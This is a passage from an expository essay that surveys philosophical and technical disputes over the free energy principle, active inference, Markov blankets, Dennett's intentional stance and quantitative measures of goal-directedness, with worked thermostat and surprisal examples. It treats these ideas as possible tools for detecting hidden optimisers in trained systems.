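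This reply keeps the principle general but makes it much less useful for picking out optimisers, because finding a hidden optimiser in a trained network requires a test that most systems fail. If 99% of large systems have a soft blanket, finding one in a particular system gives only about 0.01 bits of information. A candle flame would pass the test, and a bucket of water might too. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, accept something close to this, saying that most things act like models of their surroundings at some level of description. They even describe an organism's environment as an agent that models the organism and infers how best to disperse its energy.

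The objections apply to different versions of the principle. The attack on the original lemma applies only to the 2013 derivation and a close variant. The scarcity of blankets and the problem with averages affect later derivations that also start from a steady state, and Ramstead accepts much of what Raja and colleagues say about the limits of that approach. The path-based version avoids the problem of missing blankets but still has to assume that internal paths can encode beliefs. None of the objections apply to active inference models that don't rely on the derivation.

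### Blankets as tools and as boundaries

Even if a system has a Markov blanket, it may not have a physical boundary in the same place. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) distinguished two uses of the term, which Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) explain in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for analysing a statistical model. We use it to find which variables we need to predict another one. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary, such as the edge of a cell, or a useful approximation to one.

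In a model where tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, today's weather is a Markov blanket between yesterday's and tomorrow's, but it is not a physical boundary like a membrane. If a modeller added soil moisture as a second influence on tomorrow's weather, the blanket would have to include it, even though nothing outside the model had changed. Bruineberg and colleagues concluded that treating a statistical blanket as a boundary in the world requires a further argument.

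They also distinguished inference *with* a model from inference *within* a model. A forecaster who sees a barometer fall and concludes that a storm is near is making an inference with a model. Saying that the barometer itself infers the storm places the inference within the system that the model describes. Writing down a model of a barometer that contains beliefs isn't enough to justify moving from the first claim to the second.

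Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that the two kinds of blanket are one mathematical object in different settings. Similarly, the number 1 is the same whether we treat it as a whole number, with no other whole number between it and 2, or as a real number, with infinitely many real numbers between it and 2. He also defends an instrumentalist reading of the principle. He argues that for instrumentalists, who regard scientific models as useful fictions, there is no robust difference between inference with a model and inference within one.

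The point about numbers is fair, but it doesn't establish when a set of variables marks the boundary of a real thing. If "the bacterium infers" means only that a useful model of the bacterium contains inference, as the instrumentalist reply holds, we can't conclude that the bacterium has an ability that a falling stone lacks. We would need evidence that a model with inference works better than one without it for the bacterium but not for the stone.

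Seth and colleagues prefer a continuum. A researcher might start with a blanket as a statistical tool and add details, such as how a cell produces its own membrane, until the model makes specific claims about a real boundary. They similarly distinguish being a model from having one. In a Watt governor, weights swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, partly closing the steam valve. An observer can describe the governor as a model of its environment, but it doesn't use a model to control the engine.

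On their account, we have grounds for saying that a system has a model if saying so leads to new, testable predictions. The controller that would check a second thermometer if the first seemed faulty meets this condition, but the metal strip doesn't.

### Confusing the map with the territory

Two other philosophers, Thomas van Es and Mel Andrews, warn against assuming that the mathematics describes something the organism itself does. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson describe and then criticise both positions in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*. Van Es holds that an organism only looks as if it predicts and minimises free energy. He accepts that there are real statistical relations between the organism and its surroundings, but thinks the generative model that captures them belongs to the scientist. Andrews thinks the free energy principle has no specific target and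 is closer to pure mathematics than to a model of anything.

Ramstead and colleagues, in a paper revised in 2025, say that the charge of confusing map and territory is itself a fallacy. They argue that free-energy models contain two separate maps. The scientist's map is the generative model, a joint distribution over everything in the system, inside and out. The organism's map is the belief about the outside that its internal states encode. A scientist can therefore model an organism that "behaves as if it were a map" without mistaking one map for the other.

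The reply works, but only because it uses "inference" in such a weak sense. Ramstead and colleagues count anything that estimates a statistic of something else as performing a form of Bayesian inference. On one reading they discuss, anything coupled to another thing models it in a "very trivial sense". The depth of a puddle would then count as an estimate of recent rainfall. They also say we needn't assume that a particle is "literally performing inference", since they are only describing it as if it were. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) similarly describes objects that look like they perform inference, and grants that the model may not represent the system faithfully in a literal sense. Van Es could accept nearly all of this, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether "inference" is a good word for it.

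Ramstead and colleagues also argue that the free-energy principle provides the best possible model of a system. This argument relies on the maximum entropy principle, a method from statistical physics that Raja and colleagues had suggested as an alternative. The method chooses the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond what we already know. For example, if we know only that a room's temperature averages 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, it chooses a bell curve. Ramstead and colleagues argue that minimising free energy and maximising entropy are two ways of stating the same problem, and that a free-energy model is therefore optimal given what we know.

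But "optimal" is relative to that knowledge. If we believe the average is 20 degrees when it is really 17, the optimal model is still a bell curve around 20. Ramstead and colleagues accept this, and say that the results of any real application depend mostly on the generative model the scientist chooses. They also compare trying to falsify the principle to trying to falsify calculus. So the argument may show that scientists should use these models, but it gives no evidence about how a thermostat or a brain works.

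### Realism without literal truth

Kirchhoff and colleagues argue, against instrumentalists, that we can learn what real systems are like from free-energy models. In their account, the instrumentalist argument is roughly that free-energy models distort the systems they describe, that realism requires models to be literally true, and that realism about these models is therefore false. They reject the second premise, which they call the "literalist fallacy". Physicists learn about real slopes by imagining frictionless planes, and about real engines from the Carnot engine, an ideal engine that nobody can build. A model can include real things, such as neurons, alongside convenient fictions.

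Idealisation doesn't establish instrumentalism. But with a frictionless plane, we know which part is idealised, because physicists leave out friction and keep gravity. In the free-energy case, the dispute is about whether inference really happens in the system or is an invention of the model. Kirchhoff and colleagues count variational free energy itself as an invention, and say that systems don't literally minimise it. They think real organisms keep surprisal low, and that a model of free energy helps us understand how. But a room with a heater also tends to stay at temperatures with low surprisal, so keeping surprisal low is far from enough to show that a system makes inferences.

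A stronger claim draws on the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who argues that a system can literally perform approximate inference without calculating any probabilities, as long as its states come close to those it would have if it were computing the exact answer. Researchers can test this, at least for small problems, by working out the exact answer and comparing. But a lookup table with the right entries would also pass, so the test measures the system's results and not how it gets them.

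In a revised version, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson (2022) defend realism about active inference models based on the principle, rather than about the principle itself. This position is easier to assess, because such a model can describe a particular system, such as a rat finding its way through a maze, and can be wrong about it. In a shorter account of the paper, Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff add that realists would expect a model to predict well if it contains enough truth. That supports some kind of realism about a successful model, but we still have to find out which of its parts explain its success.

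Kirchhoff (2025), in *The Idealized Mind*, extends the argument to cognitive science generally, including claims about representation and computation in the brain. Friston, responding in *The Physics of 'As If'*, takes Kirchhoff to conclude that we can describe the brain as engaged in probabilistic inference only by idealising it. Friston partly disagrees. By "as if" he means a mathematical equivalence, which he thinks can be exact at a suitable scale. He says an astronomer describing how the Moon moves through space can treat it, without approximation, as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, whereas someone who wants to land there needs a description that includes the craters. In the same way, he argues, a description in terms of inference can be exact for the activity of large groups of neurons, even though it wouldn't fit each neuron.

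The comparison helps to explain what Friston means, but an exact equivalence doesn't establish what a system is doing. For the microscopic bead in a bowl of water, "moving towards lower energy" and "moving towards lower surprisal" are exactly equivalent, but few people would conclude that the bead is thinking about probabilities. Friston says that the equivalence "lends itself to multiple interpretations". The equivalence also holds only when the derivation's assumptions hold, so the objections of Biehl and Aguilera and their colleagues matter here too. To use it for a real brain, researchers would have to show that those assumptions hold, at least approximately, at their chosen scale.

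The most recent proposal comes from Wu and Jiang (2026), in *Reclaiming Realism for Active Inference Models*. They agree with Kirchhoff and colleagues about the literalist fallacy but think the diagnosis has limitations. Under their "Emergent Pattern Realism", a model deserves to be taken as real if it captures a weakly emergent pattern that doesn't depend on anyone's mind. A traffic jam is a familiar example of an emergent pattern. It can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards, and it is real although no single car contains it. Wu and Jiang argue that a model can capture such a pattern even if it is heavily idealised and other models also work. (Dennett's idea of "real patterns" is similar.)

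Realists can more easily defend the claim that inference is a pattern in what a system does than the claim that the models are literally true. But two systems could share that pattern and produce it in completely different ways, so a brain that calculates and a brain that follows learned shortcuts might both count as performing inference.

### What "performs inference" would mean

The claim that a metal-strip thermostat performs inference about the temperature of a room means something quite different under each of these positions, as the table shows.

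| Position | What the claim would mean | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Van Es's instrumentalism | Scientists can usefully model the thermostat as inferring | The model is useful |
| Ramstead and colleagues | The strip's bend tracks the room's temperature, as an estimate would | A blanket, and a reliable relation across it |
| Hohwy's approximate inference | The strip's states are close to those that exact inference would produce | A comparison with the exact Bayesian answer |
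| Friston's "as if" | The thermostat's motion is mathematically equivalent to inference at some scale | Evidence that the derivation's assumptions hold at that scale |
| Wu and Jiang | Inference is a real pattern in the thermostat's behaviour | Evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the observer |
| Seth and colleagues, on having a model | The thermostat uses a model of the room | New predictions that come true |

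A thermostat could satisfy several of these without containing anything that an engineer would recognise as a calculation. The weather computer differs in a way we can explain without the free-energy principle. It stores the forecast's error variance as a separate number and uses it to weigh the forecast against the thermometer reading. Its estimate was 12 degrees because that variance was set to twice the thermometer's. If an engineer makes the two variances equal, the estimate moves to 11.5, although the forecast and the reading haven't changed. The thermostat's metal strip has no such number to change. An engineer can make the strip stiffer or move the switch, but this changes how the thermostat responds to temperature, not how much weight it gives one source of information over another.

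## Disputes over whether the principle explains behaviour

The free-energy principle may not help explain what a thermostat does, even if the derivation is sound and the thermostat does behave as if it were inferring the room's temperature. Steven Byrnes (2023) makes this complaint about both thermostats and brains in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the circuit that regulates heart rate. He has no objection to the hypothesis that the cortex predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors, because that could turn out to be true or false.

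### Whether the principle rules anything out

The principle is a theorem about things that persist, so nothing that persists and meets its assumptions could violate it. Byrnes calls it an unfalsifiable tautology, but adds that every proved theorem is unfalsifiable in this sense, and some are extremely useful. Noether's theorem, for example, links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. Because the laws are the same in every direction, a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps its angular momentum. A physicist could prove this without mentioning Noether's theorem, but would repeat most of the steps in its proof. Mathematical trivia is just as certain, but people can ignore it without running into it in other work.

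Byrnes regards the free-energy principle as trivia, because every claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without it. He also suggests a quick way to check a claim that the principle implies some behaviour, which is to look for a simple thing that maintains itself but doesn't behave that way. For example, a thermostat is a good counterexample to the claim that the principle implies curiosity.

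Roman Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, points out that Ramstead and colleagues themselves compare the principle to Noether's theorem, as a tool for deriving equations that scientists can then test. He thinks the theory of agency is in active inference, which he prefers to treat as inspired by the principle and not derived from it. *The two conceptions of active inference* argues that if we accept active inference as a physical theory of agents, it follows trivially that humans conform to it, but not that their neurons carry out its calculations.

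Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, also call the principle a framework rather than a testable hypothesis. They say its value lies in the testable models it leads to, such as those of how people move their eyes to gather information. The psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, find this "a little too clever". They accept that nobody can falsify a framework, but argue that we can still ask which mental phenomena it helps to explain. Its supporters have often answered "all of them", and that claim could be false.

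Supporters also compare the principle to natural selection, which can sound just as circular when "the fittest" means whatever survives. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) notes that almost nobody concludes that natural selection has no empirical content. The comparison works only if scientists can find out what an animal expects without first watching the behaviour they want to explain. Biologists can often do the equivalent for fitness, for example by using the colours of moths and local trees to predict which moths birds will eat. Vision researchers have done something similar for a few expectations, such as that light comes from above, but nobody has a comparable measurement for most of what people do.

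More specific theories make claims that could turn out to be false. Predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by minimising prediction errors, usually includes the claim that lower levels of the brain pass only the errors up to higher levels. Colin Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, asks what happens when you open your front door and see an elephant. Suppose there are 1,024 things it could be. If the error signal contains only "right" or "wrong", the higher level will need about 512 guesses on average. If the signal contains the full difference between the guess and the elephant, one guess is enough, but the lower level could have sent a description of the elephant just as efficiently. Klein accepts that the trade-off sometimes favours error signals, as in some models of early vision and motor control, but biological evidence is needed to tell whether it does in a given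 part of the brain.

### Neurons that play Pong

*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* goes further than Byrnes and asserts that the principle has never led to a new, testable prediction about the brain or behaviour. Leventov's best candidate for a counterexample is DishBrain, an experiment that Kagan and colleagues published in 2022. They grew human or rodent neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simulated game of Pong. The electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. If neurons act to make their input more predictable, they should get better at hitting the ball. The researchers reported apparent learning within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions. Learning over time also depended on feedback about the results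 of the neurons' actions.

This was a real test, because the neurons could have failed to improve. It also avoids the usual difficulty about expectations, since random stimulation is hard to predict whatever the neurons expect. But average rallies seem to have been only about one hit long, so the neurons were still poor players. (Other scientists published objections to the paper's description of the neurons as sentient, which is a separate question from whether they learned.)

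Leventov thinks the result would be hard to explain without active inference. Alternatively, random stimulation may work as a punishment, which would make this ordinary reinforcement learning. He also says that active inference becomes a form of reinforcement learning in a limiting case, so it is hard to use results like this to decide between the two. A better test would deliver the same amount of stimulation after hits and misses and vary only how predictable it was.

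### The dark room

If living things minimise surprise, we might expect them to find a dark, silent room and stay there. In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss this in a dialogue, writing as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher respectively. Surprise depends on the model that assigns the probabilities, and Thornton argues that this creates a dilemma. If an agent's probabilities are just the frequencies of its raw sensations, it should block out its senses or move to the dullest place available. If it can have any model at all, the problem goes away, but "agents reduce surprise" then seems true by definition.

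Friston replies that the objection confuses the entropy of the input, which depends only on how varied the input is, with average surprisal, which also depends on what the agent expects. Suppose ordinary surroundings are light 90% of the time and the room is always dark. One agent gives light a probability of 90%, and a cave animal gives darkness a probability of 99%.

| Bits per observation | Dark room | Ordinary surroundings |
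|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the input | 0 | 0.47 |
| Average surprisal for the first agent | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| Average surprisal for the cave animal | 0.01 | 5.98 |

The dark room has the lowest entropy, but an agent that doesn't expect darkness would find it very surprising and should leave. Some animals do live in caves, and Friston says that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", adding that the tautology is deliberate.

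The answer works only if the agent's expectations don't adapt. Suppose the first agent's 90% expectation of light is based on nine light observations and one dark one. After 90 more dark observations, a simple count would give darkness a probability of 91%, and its surprisal would fall to 0.14 bits. The agent could therefore minimise surprise by staying in the dark and coming to expect it. For the agent to leave, its expectation of light has to stay high despite the evidence, whereas an ordinary forecast should be updated.

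Thornton also imagines four surprise-minimising robots that film football, each with its own way of assigning probabilities to an image. A pink elephant on the pitch appears as a pink blob. The first robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second does nothing, because it expects images to consist of blobs. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognises an elephant and flees. Friston replies that evolution or a designer would select the robot whose model has the lowest average free energy. But a designer who wanted good footage would use a different standard, because a robot that expected a blank wall and filmed one would have very low free energy. Clark objects that even in nature many species share a woodland, and it isn't clear what it would mean for one of them to be optimal.

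Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They say hunger doesn't solve the problem, because someone lying in the dark could predict quite accurately that they will get hungrier and then die. They also reject the answer that people leave because they predict they don't linger in dark rooms. They compare it to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's use of reinforcement to explain behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them, and Skinner's answer was that they reinforce themselves. Sun and Firestone think "self-prediction" has the same weakness. Either people don't make such predictions, or we can invent one to explain anything they do, for example that people dance because they predict they won't stay still.

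There were two main replies. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) says that agents have optimistic predictions, some built into the body. An animal in a famine still expects adequate blood sugar, and it looks for food to make that expectation true. Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely instead on expected free energy, which rewards information gain. A room with nothing left to learn offers no information gain, so an agent that plans ahead may leave even if its prediction errors rise for a while.

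Sun and Firestone answer the first reply with a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip supplies nutrients and a thermostat keeps the body comfortable. The room would satisfy every prediction about the body, yet few people would want to stay. Supporters could add optimistic predictions about seeing friends and going for walks, but these count as optimistic only because the person wants those things. An ascetic's optimistic predictions would be about solitary meditation. Sun and Firestone also argue that information gain does not explain why people replay favourite songs that have little left to teach them, or why a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip. Seth, Millidge and colleagues also do not specify how far ahead an agent should try to reduce its errors.

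The theory therefore doesn't predict that people will sit in dark rooms. But the answers to that objection succeed by adding food, water, company and everything else people care about to the prior, or by adding a separate reward for information. Van de Cruys and colleagues maintain that the theory is testable, because everything else must follow once researchers have specified the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. This would be a good test if researchers fixed the expectations in advance, but if they infer them from what the animal does, the prior is only a record of its preferences.

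### The thermostat quiz

Byrnes argues that the free-energy description also makes simple systems harder to think about. He asks what happens to a heated room if the thermostat's spring is a bit sticky, if two thermostats control the heater through an AND gate or an OR gate, or if the heater can start only once an hour. He leaves the answers to the reader. One way to work them out is to take a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room that loses 2 degrees an hour with the heater off and gains 4 with it on.

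A sticky spring makes the switch move late. If it turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, the room takes an hour to cool and half an hour to warm up again, so the heater starts 16 times a day. With half as much stickiness, the temperature would vary half as much but the heater would start twice as often. Engineers often build in some stickiness so that the heater starts less often.

Suppose a room has two thermostats, set to 18 and 20. With an AND gate, the heater runs only when both call for heat, so the room stays near 18. With an OR gate, either can turn it on, so the room stays near 20. If one thermostat gets stuck off, the AND gate leaves the room unheated, while the OR gate lets the other thermostat run the heater.

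Without stickiness, the limit of one start an hour makes the room colder on average. The heater switches off as soon as the room reaches 20 degrees and may then have to wait before restarting. The room settles into a cycle of 20 minutes of heating and 40 minutes of cooling, between about 18.7 and 20 degrees. With the sticky spring, the limit makes no difference because the starts are already 90 minutes apart.

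We can describe all this in terms of free energy, but mostly after we have found the answers. With the sticky spring, the heater may be on or off at 20 degrees, so a modeller has to add the position of the switch as a variable. For the two thermostats, a modeller might naturally give each a bell-curve preference of the same width, centred on its setting, and multiply them. The combined preference is centred on 19 degrees, which is wrong for both gates. A modeller could choose a better preference, but would first have to work out what the gate does. With the hourly limit, the room spends equal time at every temperature between 18.7 and 20. All those temperatures have the same surprisal, so we can't use the slope of surprisal to predict when the heater will start.

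Leventov replies that engineers design thermostats, whereas brains and large neural networks grow or learn, and we have no wiring diagram for them that is as easy to read. He values the principle as a general language for discussing agents whose design we don't know. This is a reasonable defence, since the quiz is about systems for which control theory works especially well. But it only shows that another method could be useful. For active inference to be that method, it has to predict something about a brain or a network that we couldn't work out as easily in another way.

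Byrnes and Leventov have a similar disagreement about a lizard that moves between warm and cool places. Byrnes supposes, for the sake of argument, that the lizard's brain runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and says we should then describe it that way. Leventov answers that we have no more reason to attribute reinforcement learning to a lizard than to attribute active inference to it, and that we should see which predicts its behaviour better. Comparing predictions is the right way to study a real lizard, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, who had already stipulated which algorithm the brain runs.

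### Predicting and choosing

In some active inference descriptions, a thermostat "predicts" that the room will stay at 20 degrees. Byrnes calls this an implicit prediction, and contrasts it with the explicit predictions of a weather computer, which produces a signal now that is meant to match a different signal later. If the computer forecasts 20 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 15, engineers can use the error to improve the next forecast. If someone opens a window and the room falls to 15, the thermostat turns on the heater without changing its 20-degree setting. Byrnes worries that using one word for both hides the cortex's ability to build detailed models and use them to plan, which the thermostat lacks.

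Leventov complains that Byrnes doesn't define the two terms. This is a little unfair, because Byrnes's description of the weather computer works well enough as a definition of explicit prediction. Leventov does concede that the path-based version of the principle covers beliefs about the present, but he finds it unconvincing when papers move from these to beliefs about the future with a sentence or two of intuition. *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation* raises a similar problem with the vocabulary of predictive coding. When such a network "infers the hidden causes" of an image, it finds the parameter values that best reproduce the image. A physical model of a gas, by contrast, can predict that the pressure will rise if we compress the gas.

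Byrnes also argues that correcting a prediction and choosing an action are different learning problems. If a system predicts 18 degrees and the thermometer reads 21, the error shows that the prediction was 3 degrees too low. But if the system has a target of 20 degrees, runs the heater at medium power and gets 18, the result doesn't show what high power would have done. The system has to try high power or use a model to predict its effect. Byrnes concludes that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for the two problems, even if one equation covers both.

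Leventov accepts that the problems of perception and action are usually separate, but thinks we should also study how they work together, since perception exists to guide action. Both views can be right, because an equation for the whole system doesn't specify how its parts learn. With a good enough model, an agent could calculate the effect of high power without trying it, which narrows the gap between the two problems. The error-correcting and score-minimising forecasters differed in the same way.

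### Wanting without expecting

In a later addition to his post, Byrnes says that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it, which he finds deeply incompatible with active inference. Someone who has always been poor doesn't expect to win the lottery but would still accept a winning ticket. Sims answers on the theory's behalf that a deeper expectation of staying fed outweighs the expectation of remaining poor. This raises the question of why years of hunger wouldn't weaken the deeper expectation. Sims suggests that evolution has built such expectations into the body, but grants that extending the theory this far may leave it without empirical content.

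*What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) argues that attempts to solve the dark-room problem with prediction alone either don't fit the evidence or require impossible amounts of computation. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) explains how Klein developed part of this argument in 2020. To make a thirsty person drink, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to survive the evidence that they aren't drinking. But if they learn that the water is contaminated, they should revise the prediction at once. We could build in an exception for contaminated water, but we would need others for religious fasts, hunger strikes and countless other situations. If desires are separate from predictions, the person stops wanting that water and leaves their other beliefs alone.

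Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, make a related objection about movement. In some versions of the theory, a person moves a hand to a mug by predicting that it is already there. The prediction needs high precision, meaning a high weight relative to the sensory evidence. Suppose the mug is 30 centimetres away and the prediction gets nine times the weight of the evidence. The combined estimate puts the hand 27 centimetres towards the mug when it hasn't moved. Giving more weight to the evidence would make the estimate more accurate but weaken the push to move. Yet people can monitor a reach and correct it when something disturbs it, which requires them to represent both where the hand is and where they want it.

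Yon and colleagues also mention disorders that separate the two states. People with an addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe will have no effect.

Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that desires and predictions are not essentially different, and that precision determines whether a prediction leads someone to change the world or is revised to fit it. For a hunger striker, social or political expectations have temporarily gained more precision than the body's expectation of food. A child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics may treat this as a goal until poor results turn it into an ordinary belief, which she then revises. Clark, in *Agency, choice, and the predictive mind*, similarly describes desires as webs of prior beliefs. This explains how a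 state could change between serving as a goal and serving as a belief. The reaching hand is harder to explain, because the person needs both roles at the same moment.

Pessimistic predictions are even harder for the principle to explain. Sun and Firestone describe someone who is going out for the evening, predicts that they will drink too much, and takes less cash to prevent it. If people acted to make their predictions true, this prediction should lead the person to drink more. Similarly, people who expect a stock-market crash don't usually try to cause one.

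Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, give the best reply. They distinguish models of motor control, which don't need desires, from models of decisions, which contain terms for what an agent wants and how strongly. They illustrate this with simulations of an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons.

Expected free energy can handle the drinker as well. Suppose the prior preference gives staying sober a probability of 0.9. The person expects to get drunk with probability 0.7 if they take plenty of cash and 0.2 if they take only a little. The expected surprisals under the preference are 1.64 and 0.54 nats, and subtracting the information gained by seeing how the evening turns out leaves scores of 1.03 and 0.04. The person takes less cash because that option has the lower score. The forecast and the preference are separate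 distributions, so the person can expect to get drunk if they take plenty of cash without having that as a goal.

Junker and colleagues argue that this is now a different theory. In the optimistic version, agents have only predictions, some of them favourable. In the version with expected free energy, an agent can believe it is in one state and want to be in another, which is the traditional division between belief and desire associated with David Hume. Supporters therefore have to choose between a theory with only one kind of mental state and one that can explain all of our behaviour. Yon and colleagues had welcomed a step in this direction, but warned that it would separate animals, which have predictions about the future, from things like viruses that minimise errors without such predictions.

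Krupnik (2025) argues in *Born to act* that the dichotomy between belief and desire is unnecessary and that desire is itself a hierarchy of inferences. The hierarchy begins with a general inference about how the agent's feelings are changing and ends with the precision of particular plans. This could be a good account of where desires come from. But to explain the drinker's case, the hierarchy must be able to favour a sober evening while the agent predicts a drunken one. A state that does this has the role of a desire, even if inference produced it.

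## The intentional stance and measures of goal-directedness

If we know what the drinker wants and expects, we can predict that they will take less cash, without knowing anything about their brain. Daniel Dennett based a theory of mind on such predictions. On his account, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably, and in some detail, by assuming it has them. This would let us decide whether a trained predictor has a goal without first finding the goal inside it. Several researchers have turned the idea into numerical measures of goal-directedness.

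### Dennett's three stances

Suppose we want to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we would trace the currents through its circuits. From the design stance, we would work out the move from its program, assuming it runs as its makers intended, much as we assume an alarm clock will ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we would assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and ask which move is best. This takes seconds if only one move avoids checkmate. The intentional stance is also riskier, because the computer may play nonsense if a chip overheats, and then we have to go back to the circuits.

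Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground is no help, because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a thermostat, "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The case for the stance is much stronger for the network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, which plays Go well even without search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

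Dennett thought the difference between a thermostat and a person was a matter of degree. Nothing in a thermostat's mechanism is specifically about heat. If we connected it to a float and a valve, it would control the water level in a tank. But if we gave the thermostat more sensors and ways to act, such as closing windows and ordering fuel, fewer interpretations would fit, and attributing beliefs about the house to it would be more useful.

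In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett asked whether such beliefs are real or just a convenient fiction. He answered that a pattern is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail, even if we then have to correct some errors. For example, a picture made of 1,000 black or white dots might show regular stripes, with ten dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 1,000 bits. Describing the stripes takes very few bits, and giving the position of each wrong dot takes about 10 bits, so the total is not much over 100.

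Dennett's main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Certain groups of cells, called gliders, move one cell diagonally every four steps, so we can predict where an undisturbed glider will be after 400 steps without updating a single cell. A chess computer can also be built from such patterns, and we could predict its moves with far less calculation by asking which move is best than by updating every cell. This saving justifies taking the intentional stance. Two people may still prefer different descriptions, one simpler and the other more accurate, and Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which was right.

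### A lookup table that behaves like a person

The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that behaving intelligently isn't enough to make something intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, and a machine that finds the conversation so far in the list and prints the next line. The machine would talk like an intelligent person, and the intentional stance would predict its replies very well, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own.

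Dennett replied that nobody could build Block's machine. If the other speaker has only ten sensible things to say at each of 50 turns, its table needs entries for 10⁵⁰ conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A real machine that talked this well would have to work out its replies more compactly, so it would need the kind of internal organisation that Block's machine lacks.

Block needed only a machine possible in principle, so his objection still counts against defining intelligence by behaviour alone. Dennett's reply is more useful to someone studying a real network, but it applies only when the range of behaviour is wide, because small lookup tables do exist. Chess programmers have computed the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program can play those endings perfectly by looking up each move. We can predict its play very well by assuming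 that it wants to win, although it compares no plans during the game. The search took place earlier, when the programmers computed the table. So the intentional stance can identify the outcome a system reaches, but not whether the system uses internal search to reach it.

### The odds that a system is an agent

Orseau and colleagues choose between stances by calculation. They call a system a "device" when we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" when we describe it by a goal it acts to achieve. They give the two descriptions equal prior probability, calculate the probability of the observed behaviour under each, and apply Bayes' rule.

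In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A device's next move depends only on its last move and the type of cell in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) possible rules. An agent's goal is to reach one particular balloon, and it occasionally makes a mistake. The calculation averages over all the rules and all the goals.

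When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves had a surprisal of 18.2 nats under the device description and 11.3 under the agent description. The difference of 6.85 nats gives odds of about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A route to the blue balloon that took 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

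The result depends on which kinds of agents and devices we allow. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Agents that could change goals explained this best, with a surprisal of 30.3 nats, compared with 64.5 for devices. Agents with a single fixed goal did worst, at 92.1, so the triangle would have counted as a device if the calculation had included only those agents. After 100 random moves, the calculation gave a 92% probability of a device, because it compared only devices, with a surprisal of 141.6 nats, and agents, with 144.1. Both predicted the moves worse than guessing evenly among the four possible moves, which would have given 138.6.

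The result also depends on how we measure the complexity of a description. If we count only program length, the agent description has a limited advantage. A general program for pursuing goals is itself a device, so we can describe any agent as a device by adding that program's fixed length, and the agent description can be shorter by at most that amount. If we also count computing time, the device description of a planner incurs a large penalty. But this framework doesn't count the computing time agents need for planning, so Orseau and colleagues warn that everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest an extra penalty on goals to compensate. Dennett's idea of predicting with less effort therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to measure effort.

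### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by attributing a particular goal to it than by guessing at random. They call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each level of success that a system could have at the goal, find the most random way of choosing that achieves that level.
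2. Use each of these as a prediction of the real system's choices, and keep the one that predicts best.
3. Subtract the average log probability that random guessing gives the choices from the average log probability that this best prediction gives them.

Because of the first step, a clumsy system can still count as having a goal. The step also requires no assumptions about the system beyond how well it performs.

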